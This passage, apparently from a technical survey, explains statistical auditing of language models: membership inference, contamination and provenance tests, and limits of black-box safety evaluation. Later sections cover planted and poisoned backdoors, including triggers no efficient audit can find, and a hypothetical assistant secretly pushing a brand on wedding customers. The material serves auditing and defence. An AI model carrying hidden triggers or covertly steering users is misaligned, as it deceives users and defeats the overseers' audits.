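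Multidimensional scaling then gives each model a position so that the distances between positions match the measured ones as closely as possible. For example, three models at distances of 3, 4 and 5 from one another become the corners of a right-angled triangle. Larger collections may need more than two dimensions. The auditor trains an ordinary classifier on the positions of the labelled models and uses it to classify the audited model.

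### The discriminative factorisation

The map is only as good as the prompts behind it. Questions about knitting will probably do little to separate models trained on political discussions from models that were not. Helm and colleagues formalise this by writing the squared distance on each prompt as a sum of r parts:

e_q(i, j) = α₁(q)φ₁(i, j) + … + α_r(q)φ_r(i, j).

Each part represents one direction in which models can differ. The weight α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly a prompt probes that direction. The nonnegative term φ measures how much the two models differ along it. Suppose r = 1 and a pair of models has φ = 0.5. A question about taxation with α = 0.8 separates them by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and a question about knitting with α = 0 separates them by 0.

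Such a factorisation always exists, because the auditor could give every possible prompt its own direction. It is useful when r is small, because a few prompts then cover all the directions. The zero-set probability ρ of a direction is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt has α = 0 for that direction.

The theory's first main assumption is that ρ is below 1 for every direction, so the auditor's prompts have some chance of probing each one. The second is that models with and without H still have different response distributions after embedding.

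Helm and colleagues conclude that any property that cannot be known from a single model can be inferred better than chance from a labelled collection of models. However, the second assumption excludes properties that do not affect the responses, such as the order of a model's hidden units.

With two equally common classes, n labelled models and m random prompts, the theorem is

P(no classifier on the map beats chance) ≤ ρ₁ᵐ + … + ρ_rᵐ + γ(n).

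Each ρᵐ is the probability that all m prompts miss one direction. The last term covers the risk of having too few labelled models. It approaches zero as n grows, at a rate that depends on how the classes are arranged on the map. In the simplest case, where each class has a normal distribution of the same shape, the classifier's excess error is proportional to the number of dimensions divided by n.

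### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose there is one direction, 70 percent of prompts miss it, and the auditor will accept a 5 percent chance of failure. Helm and colleagues allot half of this tolerance to the prompts and half to the labelled models. The auditor then needs

0.7ᵐ ≤ 0.025, so m ≥ ln(0.025)/ln(0.7) = 10.3.

Eleven prompts suffice if there are enough labelled models to keep γ(n) at or below 0.025. With ten prompts, the chance of missing the direction is 2.8 percent, which is slightly too high.

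Success in this calculation only requires some classifier on the map to be right more than half the time, so 51 percent would count. The auditor may also fail to find the best classifier. A stronger version of the theorem replaces the chance benchmark with one close to the lowest error that any classifier could achieve from the models' responses, but it requires an embedding that never gives two different responses the same numbers.

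In practice the auditor knows neither r nor ρ and has to estimate them from the labelled models. Helm and colleagues build a matrix with a row for each prompt and a column for each pair of models, and estimate how many directions explain most of it. They then split the prompts into those with weights near zero and those with larger weights. Neither step requires knowing what the prompts are about.

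### Three audits with labelled models

Helm and colleagues tested the method on three properties. In each experiment, one set of prompts was related to H and another was meant to be unrelated to it.

| Experiment | Models | Hidden property H | Related prompts | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100 versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Training on questions and answers about politics and government | Questions about politics and government | Questions on topics absent from all the fine-tuning data |
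| System prompt | 100 configurations of mistral-small | One sentence telling the model to prefer natural, time-tested approaches | Requests for recommendations | Factual questions |
| Document access | 120 configurations of ministral-8b | Access to a fictional company's restricted finance or personnel files | Questions about finance and personnel | General questions about the company |

In all three experiments, related prompts gave the lowest error, unrelated prompts the highest, and a mixture of the two fell in between. Prompts that the method selected as informative also gave lower error than the mixture. In the document experiment, with 80 labelled models, ten of these selected prompts brought the error close to zero, while about 20 prompts selected as uninformative still left an error above 10 percent.

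Even the unrelated prompts did better than chance. Few prompts seem to have a weight of exactly zero. A question about sport, for example, might touch on betting laws. The bound therefore rests on an idealised distinction. The method's split of the prompts also matched the intended one only loosely, scoring between 0.15 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The estimated number of directions was one in every experiment, even though the restricted documents covered two subjects. Helm and colleagues suggest that small modifications generally move a model along only a few directions. They tested only three modifications, which they designed themselves, each applied to a single base model.

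### When more prompts do not help

Helm and colleagues also simulated a collection in which extra prompts could not make up for having too few models. Each simulated model had ten yes-or-no traits, and its class depended on whether it had an odd or even number of yeses. Changing any one trait changed the class, so an auditor who knew only nine of the traits would know nothing about the class.

Ten binary traits can combine in 1,024 ways, but the auditor had only 100 labelled models, so the chance that any of them shared all ten traits with a new model was about 9 percent. The classifier failed to beat chance in about half of the runs, and adding prompts did not help. With a zero-set probability of 0.7 and a tolerance of 5 percent, the prompt part of the bound would have required only 17 prompts. The auditor can know exactly where a model lies on the map without knowing which class occupies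 that region.

Few real properties are likely to follow such an awkward rule. But a concealed goal might show up differently in different models, and the auditor would then need labelled examples of each form.

### Does the audited model belong to the same population?

The theorem assumes that the labelled models and the audited model are independent draws from one population. The three experiments met this condition because the test models came from the same base model and procedure as the labelled models. An auditor testing another company's model can't be sure that it holds. If every labelled model is a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a large model from a different developer may differ greatly from all of them, and the classifier will still assign it to one of the two classes.

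The proportion of models with H also matters. The theorem assumes that it is half. Suppose a classifier is wrong for 10 percent of the models in each class, and an auditor uses it on 1,000 models, of which only ten have H. It will correctly flag nine of those ten and wrongly flag 99 of the other 990, so only 9 of the 108 flagged models, or about 8 percent, will have H.

Collecting more models of the same kind solves neither problem. Labelled models usually come from developers who disclose H or from auditors who create it themselves, and a developer who hides H may have produced it in another way. The classifier might have learned to recognise the auditors' training method instead of H.

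An auditor can test part of the assumption by ranking the models by distance. With 99 labelled models and one audited model, the auditor computes each model's average distance from the other 99. Under the null hypothesis that all 100 are exchangeable, the p-value is 1/100 if the audited model has the largest average distance. That result would give the auditor good reason to distrust the classifier's answer, even a confident one. But a lower rank would not show that the audited model belongs with the labelled models, because it could be in the middle of the map and still have acquired H in a way that none of them did.

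## Can outputs prove what a model was trained on?

Someone who suspects that a developer trained on a particular text rarely has a labelled collection of models to compare. A novelist, for example, may find that a model gives her book a surprisingly high probability. The model may have trained on the book, but a conventional plot and style would also make the text easy to predict. She needs to know what probability the model would have given the book without training on it.

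Let T be the auditor's test statistic, such as the average log-probability of a text x, and let t be its observed value. The p-value is

P(T(W₀, x) ≥ t),

where W₀ stands for the weights that training without x would have produced. An outsider can't estimate this by retraining the model many times without x, because D is secret and training is expensive. A valid test has to get the distribution of T from somewhere else, usually from a random choice that somebody made before training.

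### The published order of a benchmark

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are public sets of test questions. A model that has trained on the questions may get a score that overstates its ability. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) tests for this using the order of the questions. If every order was equally likely to be published and the model never trained on the list, the published order is no more likely than any other to get the highest log-probability. But a model that trained on the published file may have learned which question follows which, so it will tend to give that order a higher log-probability than others.

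The auditor computes the log-probability of the whole list in its published order, then in 99 random orders, and ranks the published order among them. If two shuffled orders have a higher log-probability than the published one, the p-value is 3/100. If none do, it is 1/100, the lowest possible value with 99 shuffles.

A second version of the test has no such floor. The auditor divides the list into, say, 50 blocks of neighbouring questions and, for each block, subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. These differences average zero under the null hypothesis. If they average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 1, the t-statistic is 0.4 × √50 = 2.8, and the p-value is about 0.003. For one planted benchmark, this version gave a p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹¹, which the first version could reach only with about 50 billion shuffles.

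Both versions need the log-probability of a text that the auditor supplies, so an interface that returns only generated text is not enough.

To measure the test's power, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten small test sets. The test detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times in the training data and none of the three that appeared once. In another experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies. They then audited four open models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The smallest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions. With 31 independent tests, at least one p-value that small would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time, and they treat the result as borderline.

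The test can wrongly indicate that a model trained on a benchmark if the published order of the questions isn't random, for example because they are numbered or duplicates are placed side by side. Oren and colleagues checked for this by running the test on models that could not have seen the benchmarks, such as BioMedLM, which was trained only on biomedical literature. The test still gave positive results for these models on 14 of the 57 files in MMLU, a collection of exams, so the questions in those files were probably not in random order. Benchmark creators could prevent this by shuffling the questions before publication and saying that they had done so.

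The test can also miss contamination. If a developer shuffled the questions before training, the model would show no preference for the published order. A model might also have learned the answers from the articles the questions were based on.

### The order of a training run

Most developers shuffle their training data into a random order. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses that order to test whether somebody else's model derives from a given training run. The test relies on the fact that language models tend to memorise recent training examples better than earlier ones. The title compares this to a palimpsest, a parchment on which later writing covers traces of earlier writing.

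The developer takes a random sample of n training examples and gets the log-probability of each from the suspect model. The test statistic is the rank correlation ρ between these log-probabilities and the examples' positions in the training run. If the suspect model is independent of the run, the positions are random with respect to the log-probabilities, whatever the examples contain, so the null distribution is known.

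The correlations were typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. For a correlation ρ measured on a large number of examples n, ρ√n approximately follows a standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis. A correlation of 0.01 gives a p-value of 0.16 with 10,000 examples and 0.0008 with 100,000. Some texts are easier to predict than others, which adds noise. Subtracting the log-probabilities of an independent reference model removed much of this noise and reduced the number of tokens needed by about a factor of ten.

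Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from the open Pythia and OLMo models. All but six gave p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less. In three of the weakest cases, fine-tuning had badly damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how much text these tests used. Its main text gives 100,000 tokens for Pythia and 5 million for OLMo, while its appendix gives 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens for Pythia and at least a million for OLMo. In a separate experiment on one Pythia model, 4 million tokens gave a p-value of 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ and 20 million gave 8 × 10⁻²⁰.

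The test also turned up an apparent labelling error. The documentation for a widely used Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters listed a version of the data without duplicates as the training set. The model's log-probabilities did not correlate with the order of that data, but they did correlate with the order of the original data (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰).

A rejection links the suspect model to one training run. It does not show that the two models share data, because a model trained independently on the same data in a different order should pass the test. Measures of output similarity can fail to distinguish a model derived from another from one trained independently. On one such measure, two independently trained Pythia models scored 0.80, higher than the 0.77 for one of them and its own fine-tuned version.

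An outside auditor cannot run this test without knowing the order of the developer's training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

### When the suspect provides only text

If the suspect model's interface returns text without log-probabilities, the developer can estimate them by sampling. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested this on OLMo-7B by sending it the first 16 tokens of each of 3 million training examples and checking whether its next token matched the original. Sampling one reply per example gave a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, and sampling four gave 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. They estimated that a typical audit with log-probabilities, covering 64 million tokens, would cost about $179 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini.

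The developer may be unable to query the suspect model and have only text that the model could have written, such as posts from a social media account. One method counts how many short phrases the text shares with each batch of training data, then tests whether later batches match more often. The method needs a lot of text. For an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens, 0.025 with 1.28 million and 0.002 with 6.4 million. After the model had trained on a further 10 percent of data, the median was still 0.044 with 19.2 million tokens.

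A second method needs far less text but more computation. The developer goes back to a late checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and repeats the last part of training several times, with the data in a new order each time. If the text came from the original model, it should be more probable under that model than under the retrained copies. With tiny models trained on children's stories, 320 tokens were enough for p-values below 0.001. For OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but a quarter of trials gave 0.06 or more. These p-values are approximate because they assume the statistic is normally distributed, and the OLMo tests used only two retrained copies. With the tiny models, the method lost power once the suspect had fine-tuned the model on as little as 1 percent of the original number of documents.

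### Was this text in the training data?

Copyright disputes usually concern particular texts, whose owners have neither a random order nor a training record. Membership inference tests whether one item was in the training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) asked this about classifiers that an outsider could only query, including one trained on hospital records. For language models, the typical evidence is that the model gives the text an unusually high probability.

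It is hard to show how a model would usually behave if it had not been trained on a given text. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can bound the false positive rate of a membership inference attack on a commercial model. This rate is the probability that the attack would wrongly flag the text, over repeated training runs that leave the text out. Researchers commonly substitute the share of other texts, known not to be in the training data, that the attack wrongly flags.

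The false positive rate estimated from other texts can differ from the true rate for x, even if those texts resemble x. Suppose that, because of chance events in training, half of the models trained without x predict it very well, but all of them predict the other unseen texts poorly. The attack then flags none of the other texts, so its estimated false positive rate is zero, but its true rate for x is 50 percent.

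In practice the other texts usually differ from x. To get texts that were certainly not in D, auditors often pick ones published after the model's training cutoff. These mention later events and may differ in topic or style, so an auditor can often tell the two groups apart without using the model. An auditor could instead compare articles from just before and just after the cutoff. But the developer may have collected that source a year earlier, so that neither group was in D. Developers may also add newer data without changing the stated cutoff.

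An author might test whether a model was trained on a book by comparing the published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have chosen Leo Osborne. A model whose developer had removed every excerpt of the book from the training data D would still find "Harry Potter" more probable, because reviews, news stories and encyclopedia articles use the name. In a causal graph, the published text influences other texts, which influence D and W, and removing the book from D does not block this path.

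*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that attacks often flag texts or images that merely resemble a training example. A defendant could demonstrate this by running the plaintiff's attack on near-copies of training examples.

Some newer methods control the share of flagged texts that were not in the training data, instead of the error rate for each text. If an auditor flags 100 texts and controls this share at 10 percent, about ten of them may be wrongly flagged, and the auditor will not know which. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this share the false identification rate. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) scores each text by how well it fits with known non-members. This approach helps when an auditor screens many texts, but the scores can mislead if the known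 non-members are newer than the texts being tested or differ from them in style.

### Markers chosen at random

Zhang and colleagues think data owners can prove that a model was trained on their data if they prepare before publishing it. An owner draws a string at random from, say, 1,000 candidates and hides it in the code of a web page. Later, the owner ranks all 1,000 strings by the probability the model gives them. If the model does not depend on which string was drawn, the chance that the hidden string is among the top ten is at most 10/1,000, or 1 percent. In general, if a rank in the top k of N candidates counts as proof of training, the false positive rate is at most k/N.

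The owner does not need to know anything else about D. The string should be meaningless and invisible to readers, so that nobody quotes it elsewhere. But it can't help with texts the owner has already published, and a developer who strips hidden code from web pages would remove the string. The bound also doesn't cover the test's power, which is probably low if the string appears only once.

A watermark spreads the random choice through the text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, and the owner words the text to favour one half. If a model's responses favour the same half, the model probably trained on the text. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that this can work when only 5 percent of the training text carries the watermark.

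Without any preparation, the owner of a text can try to make the model reproduce a long passage word for word, as the *New York Times* did in its lawsuit against OpenAI. This needs only text responses. If all plausible continuations are equally likely, the false positive rate is roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of those continuations. Nobody can count the plausible continuations of a news story, but a passage of 50 unpredictable tokens has so many that a match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The model could still have learned the passage from another site that quoted it.

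### A coin flip for each document

Researchers have to control the training to measure how much evidence a single document leaves. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues reran the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026). They paired 7,814 documents with others of similar source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose which document in each pair to insert. The Allen Institute for AI had already released a model trained on the same data in the same order, but without the insertions. That model shows how the retrained one would have behaved without the inserted documents.

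For documents that the model had never seen before, one insertion raised the average log-probability per token by 0.022 more than the increase for the paired document that was left out. That makes each token about 2 percent more likely. But arXiv papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted also gained 0.042 on average, apparently because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. An auditor who only compared the two models would mistake this gain for evidence of training on papers that neither model had seen.

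With the twin as a reference model, an inserted document had a 76.7 percent chance of scoring higher than one left out. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the test caught only 3.8 percent of inserted documents. If a publisher tested 1,000 articles and the developer had trained on 100 of them, the publisher would correctly flag about four and wrongly flag about nine. Adjusting for how predictable each token was and setting a separate threshold for each source raised the detection rate to 31.4 percent. Attacks without a reference model did little better than chance.

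Evidence adds up across documents. Using the twin, a comparison of 13 pairs had 80 percent power at the 5 percent level. Nobody outside the experiment would have the twin, but 14 pairs were enough with a model trained on the same data in a different order. With the public checkpoint from which the last stage of training began, the test needed 87 pairs. Repetition also helped. The test caught most individual papers, at a false positive rate of 1 percent, after they had been inserted between four and eight times. Fine-tuning the model into a chat assistant left 89 percent of the average effect.

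These results partly answer Zhang and colleagues. A publisher could write articles in pairs and flip a coin to decide which of each pair to publish. Thirteen pairs would give 8,192 equally likely outcomes, allowing an exact permutation test of whether the model is independent of the coin flips. The test could still reject independence if the model was trained only on other sites that had discussed the published articles. The publisher would also need token log-probabilities and a close reference model, which few commercial developers provide. The experiment covers one small model near the end of its training, when documents leave stronger traces. Each document also began at the start of a context window, which makes detection easier.

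### Whole datasets from text alone

Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many items in a collection to test whether a model was trained on it. Maini and colleagues (2024) run several membership attacks on the collection and on a comparable set that the developer could not have used, then test whether the average scores differ. Zhou, Yang and colleagues object in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) that this method needs log-probabilities and that a comparable set may not exist. Their own method uses only text responses.

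Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on an instruction dataset, in which each item has a question and a model answer. They then counted how often the fine-tuned model's responses closely matched the dataset's answers.

| Type of question | Items | Close matches before training | Close matches after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer contained in a given passage | 1,773 | 135 | 151 |
| Open question | 3,742 | 54 | 180 |
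| Classification | 2,136 | 168 | 869 |
| Information retrieval | 1,506 | 263 | 290 |

Many answers match even when the model wasn't trained on the dataset. In one question, Alice's parents have three daughters, and the model is given the names of her two sisters and has to name the third daughter. Almost any model will answer "Alice". The number of matches is therefore meaningless without a baseline, and for two of the four types the baseline is nearly as high as the count after training.

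Zhou and colleagues take several models known not to have trained on the dataset and fine-tune a copy of each on it. They then check whether the suspect model's responses are closer to those of the originals or the copies. They report perfect accuracy when the datasets compared differed in kind, and a few misses when they came from the same source. The method can fail if the developer trained on less than half of the dataset.

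As with the labelled models in the previous section, this comparison classifies the suspect model without a guaranteed false positive rate. A suspect model that is much more capable than the reference models might match more answers simply because it gets more right.

### The make-up of fine-tuning data

An auditor may want to know a statistic of the training data, such as the share of patients in a hospital's records who are women. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, tested whether such a statistic can be inferred from a model trained on conversations between patients and doctors. They fine-tuned models on 6,500 conversations in which 30, 50 or 70 percent of the patients were women, with three datasets for each share. They trained some models to predict the whole conversation and others to predict only the doctor's answer.

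The simplest attack uses black-box access. The auditor prompts the model with a phrase such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question" and lets it continue as the patient. Huang and colleagues generated 2,000 continuations for each of three prompts, used GPT-4o to label the patient's gender, and dropped the unclear cases. Their estimate is the share of women among the remaining patients.

Another attack requires knowledge of the training procedure and access to similar conversations. The auditor trains several dozen shadow models, which imitate the target, on data with known shares of women between 20 and 80 percent. They then fit a regression that predicts the share from how often words such as "her" or "ovaries" appear in a model's output. The table gives the average errors for Llama 3, in percentage points, for true shares of 30, 50 and 70 percent in that order.

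| Method | Trained on whole conversations | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for the share | 18.0, 4.0, 16.2 | 14.3, 4.9, 19.9 |
| Labelling generated patients | 0.6, 1.3, 1.3 | 23.6, 5.8, 14.0 |
| Word frequencies and shadow models | 2.5, 3.3, 5.8 | 8.3, 7.3, 10.7 |

Asking the model directly what share of the patients in its fine-tuning data were women does about as well as always guessing 50 percent. Estimates based on patients the model generates are very accurate if it learned to write the patient's side of the conversation, and 500 continuations were enough to bring the error below 2 points. If it learned only the doctor's side, the patients it generates largely reflect its earlier training. Before fine-tuning, 62.6 percent of the patients that Llama 3 generated were women, which helps explain why the error was largest when the true share of women was 30 percent.

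Medical conditions were easier to infer from models trained only on answers, probably because doctors mention them too. But the attack did badly on childbirth, the subject of 10.6 percent of the conversations. The error was 4.6 percentage points even with Llama 3 trained on whole conversations. The original model had brought up childbirth in only 0.3 percent of its continuations, and Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training had suppressed the subject.

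To get a p-value rather than an average error for the claim that half the patients were women, an auditor could rank the suspect model's estimate among the estimates for shadow models trained on data with that share. The shadow models would need to match the suspect's base model, training procedure and kind of conversation to be exchangeable with it. When Huang and colleagues used shadow models built from Llama 3 to attack a version of Llama 1 trained only on answers, the error at a true share of 30 percent rose from 6.9 to 20.2 percentage points.

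## Why can a property that affects outputs still go undetected?

The attacks on patient data failed mostly when the property had little effect on the models' outputs. But an auditor can also miss a property that does affect the outputs. The behaviour may be so rare that none of the auditor's prompts trigger it, finding it may take more computation than anyone has, or the auditor's detector may miss a difference in the data.

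### How many prompts does a rare behaviour take?

A trigger is an input condition under which a model shows behaviour that it otherwise does not show. For the shopping assistant that pushes brand A only on customers planning a wedding, the trigger is a mention of the wedding. Suppose an auditor draws prompts at random from ordinary shopping conversations, and a share ε of them mention a wedding. Each prompt misses the trigger with probability 1 − ε, so m independent prompts all miss it with probability

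(1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ e^(−εm).

The inequality holds because 1 − ε is never greater than e^(−ε). If the auditor will accept a probability η of missing the trigger altogether, it is enough that e^(−εm) ≤ η, which rearranges to

m ≥ ln(1/η)/ε.

For ε = 0.001 and η = 0.05, this is ln(20)/0.001, or 2,996 prompts. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the same formula and example. The exact minimum is slightly lower, at 2,995. The first wedding appears after 1,000 prompts on average, but an auditor who stopped at that point would have a 37 percent chance of seeing none. Reducing η to 0.01 raises the number only to 4,606, whereas a trigger ten times rarer requires ten times as many prompts.

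The auditor also has to notice the behaviour. If the assistant pushes brand A in only half of the conversations that mention a wedding, the rate of visible cases is ε/2 and the auditor needs about 6,000 prompts. The same is true if the assistant always pushes brand A but the judge model detects only half of the cases.

Random prompts are very unlikely to find a trigger chosen to be hard to guess. There are about 209 billion strings of eight lower-case letters. If one of them is the trigger and every prompt contains a random such string, the auditor needs more than 600 billion prompts for a 95 percent chance of finding it. But an auditor who already suspects that the trigger involves weddings can test that with a few dozen prompts.

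### What zero detections still allow

The same calculation gives a limit on how common a behaviour could be when the auditor has seen none of it. If the behaviour occurs in a share p of conversations, 30 independent trials all miss it with probability (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095.

With no detections in 30 trials, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the misbehavior rate is 9.5 percent. A model that misbehaved in one conversation out of eleven would have a more than 5 percent chance of passing all 30 trials. This limit is roughly 3/m for m trials, so it falls to about 1 percent with 300 trials and 0.1 percent with 3,000.

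The true rate may well be zero, so the 9.5 percent limit is not an estimate of it. The limit also applies only to conversations like the ones the auditor sampled, so thirty clean conversations about kitchenware put no limit on the rate when customers ask about medicines.

### Triggers that are more common in use

A trigger that is common in use may be rare in testing. In Srivastava's example, a developer tests a self-driving car on data with little snow, and a customer then drives it in a snowy region. An auditor then cannot estimate the average harm in use with any statistical method.

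Suppose the trigger appears in at most a share ε of test prompts and at least a share δ of prompts in use. Measure harm on a scale from 0 to 1, and let L be the difference in average harm between prompts with and without the trigger. Now compare an unsafe model with a safe one that behaves identically except on the trigger. Their average harm in use differs by at least δL. But with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ, none of the auditor's m random prompts contains the trigger, and the two models' responses then look the same. Whatever estimate the auditor makes in that case, its errors for the two models add up to at least δL. For at least one of the models, the expected error is therefore at least (δL/2)(1 − ε)ᵐ. Srivastava's proof takes a less direct route and gives a bound half as large:

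expected error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

Suppose a wedding shop adopts the assistant and half of its customers mention their wedding, so δ = 0.5. With ε = 0.001 as before, L = 1 and 100 random test prompts, the bound is 0.11, so for one of the two models the auditor's estimate is off by at least 11 percentage points on average. The bound falls to 0.046 with 1,000 prompts and 0.006 with 3,000.

The bound applies even to an auditor who knows that the model must be one of these two. It assumes that the unsafe model's outputs show no sign of the unsafe behaviour unless the prompt contains the trigger. A model that also answered ordinary questions a little differently would be easier to detect, because every prompt would provide some evidence.

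### Choosing each prompt in the light of earlier responses

An auditor does not have to sample at random, and could use each response to decide what to ask next. Srivastava constructs a trigger against which this does not help. A randomly chosen formula gives every possible prompt a number between 0 and 1, and the prompt is a trigger if its number is below ε. The formula makes the numbers of any m prompts independent, so earlier responses carry no information about prompts the auditor has not tried. The auditor then finds a trigger with probability at most εm, and in the worst case the expected error is at least

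(εL/4)(1 − εm).

This bound is much weaker than the earlier one because it contains ε in place of δ. The formula makes triggers as rare in use, on average, as they are in testing. With ε = 0.001, L = 1 and 100 prompts, the bound is 0.0002. An auditor who assumed that the model was safe would be wrong by only about 0.001 on average. A provider with a million conversations a day might still care about this, since about a thousand of them would be bad. But the theorem does not show that a model can look safe to an adaptive auditor and then misbehave in most conversations.

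Srivastava obtains this larger gap only with a cryptographic assumption. A one-way function is easy to compute but impractical to reverse, and a trapdoor is a secret that makes reversing it easy. In this construction, each prompt has two parts, and it is a trigger if the function turns the second part into the first. Random prompts are almost never triggers, but someone with the trapdoor can make every prompt a trigger, so δ can be 1.

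The construction also requires that the auditor cannot compute the function. Otherwise the auditor could pick any second part, calculate the first part from it and set off the trigger. Even with this condition, the proof has a gap. In RSA, the best-known trapdoor function, the number 1 maps to itself whatever the secret key is, so an auditor who put 1 in both parts would find a trigger. A better choice of function could avoid this, but the proof needs more than the function being one-way.

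Srivastava's paper is a single-author preprint, and its proof of another theorem, on white-box tests, still contains corrections to earlier steps. The query counts and the bound for random prompts are easy to check independently. Srivastava acknowledges that the constructions are worst cases and do not imply that typical trained models have such triggers.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

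A backdoor is a trigger that somebody has planted in a model, together with the behaviour it sets off. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could plant a backdoor and then charge applicants to tell them which digits of the requested amount to change so that the classifier approves the loan.

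They prove that the company could do this to any classifier without any efficient auditor with black-box access being able to find even one application on which the altered classifier differs from the original. An auditor is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which is also the assumption behind digital signatures that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Access to the weights would not help the auditor find a trigger either, although it might show that the classifier contains a mechanism for checking one.

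The backdoor changes the distribution of responses, so an auditor with unlimited time could find it by trying every possible application. That makes it "detectable" in the weakest sense, but no realistic number of queries will reveal it.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a stronger result for two simple kinds of neural network, in which the first layer is random and only the last layer learns from data. Even an auditor with the weights and the training data cannot efficiently tell whether such a network has a backdoor. This result assumes that certain problems are hard to solve, such as finding short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points, here in many dimensions). Nobody has proved these assumptions, but cryptographers rely on the difficulty of lattice problems. The stronger result does not cover large language models.

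If the assumptions hold, no efficient black-box test is guaranteed to find every backdoor that a skilled adversary might plant. An auditor who wants such a guarantee needs another method, such as checking how the developer trained the model. But this worst-case result doesn't show how often such backdoors occur, or that ordinary training, with no one trying to hide anything, produces differences that are equally hard to find.

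### Backdoors that a model learns from examples

Attackers usually plant backdoors in language models by adding examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a backdoor planted only through the labels of such examples cannot have this kind of protection. Suppose the examples pair prompts that satisfy a secret rule with a harmful response, and other prompts with a normal one. If the attack succeeds, the trained model applies the rule to new prompts, so the training procedure can learn the rule from examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule equally well. If the rule is too complex to learn this way, the attack also fails.

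Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt contained 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, the model had to give a hostile reply whenever the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacked models applied the rule to new prompts with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and models that the defender trained on labelled examples recovered it with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. Under a hard rule, the reply depended on a sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight. The attacked models got 82 to 87 percent of their training examples right, but on new prompts neither they nor the defender's models did better than chance.

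The result assumes that the defender has the model's weights and representative examples of prompts that do and do not set off the backdoor. Such examples can be hard to get. In another experiment, a prompt set off the backdoor when it contained every string in a particular set, and the defender had to search the weights for likely triggers. When the set had one or two strings, this worked as well as having correct labels. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95 percent accuracy within 10,000 examples.

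A black-box auditor therefore gains little from the theorem. An eight-letter password is a very easy rule to learn from examples, but the auditor may need 600 billion prompts to find the first example.

### Checking one prompt at a time

It can be easier to judge whether a particular prompt is a trigger than whether a model has one. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies the first task as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses an ordinary function that answers yes or no for each input. One input is then chosen at random as the trigger. The attacker must change the function's answer on that input while changing its answers on at most a small share of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must tell which.

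A defender with unlimited computing power can predict the function's output on a suspect input from its outputs on a small random sample of other inputs. The attacker changed so few outputs that the sample will probably contain none of them, so the prediction is based on the original function. If the actual output differs from the prediction, the input is probably the trigger. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote to reduce errors.

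The voting method works if the share of altered answers is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions of this kind can produce every possible pattern of answers. The game lets the defender read the function's full description, but the voting method needs only the function's answers.

Predicting the model's answers may take the defender too long. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever the functions can be learned efficiently from examples. They also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of moderate size, which includes programs that conceal how they work. For a large language model, the defender would need a second model that reliably predicts the first one's answers. The theorems do not show whether this is feasible for the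 models companies now sell.

### A love of owls in lists of numbers

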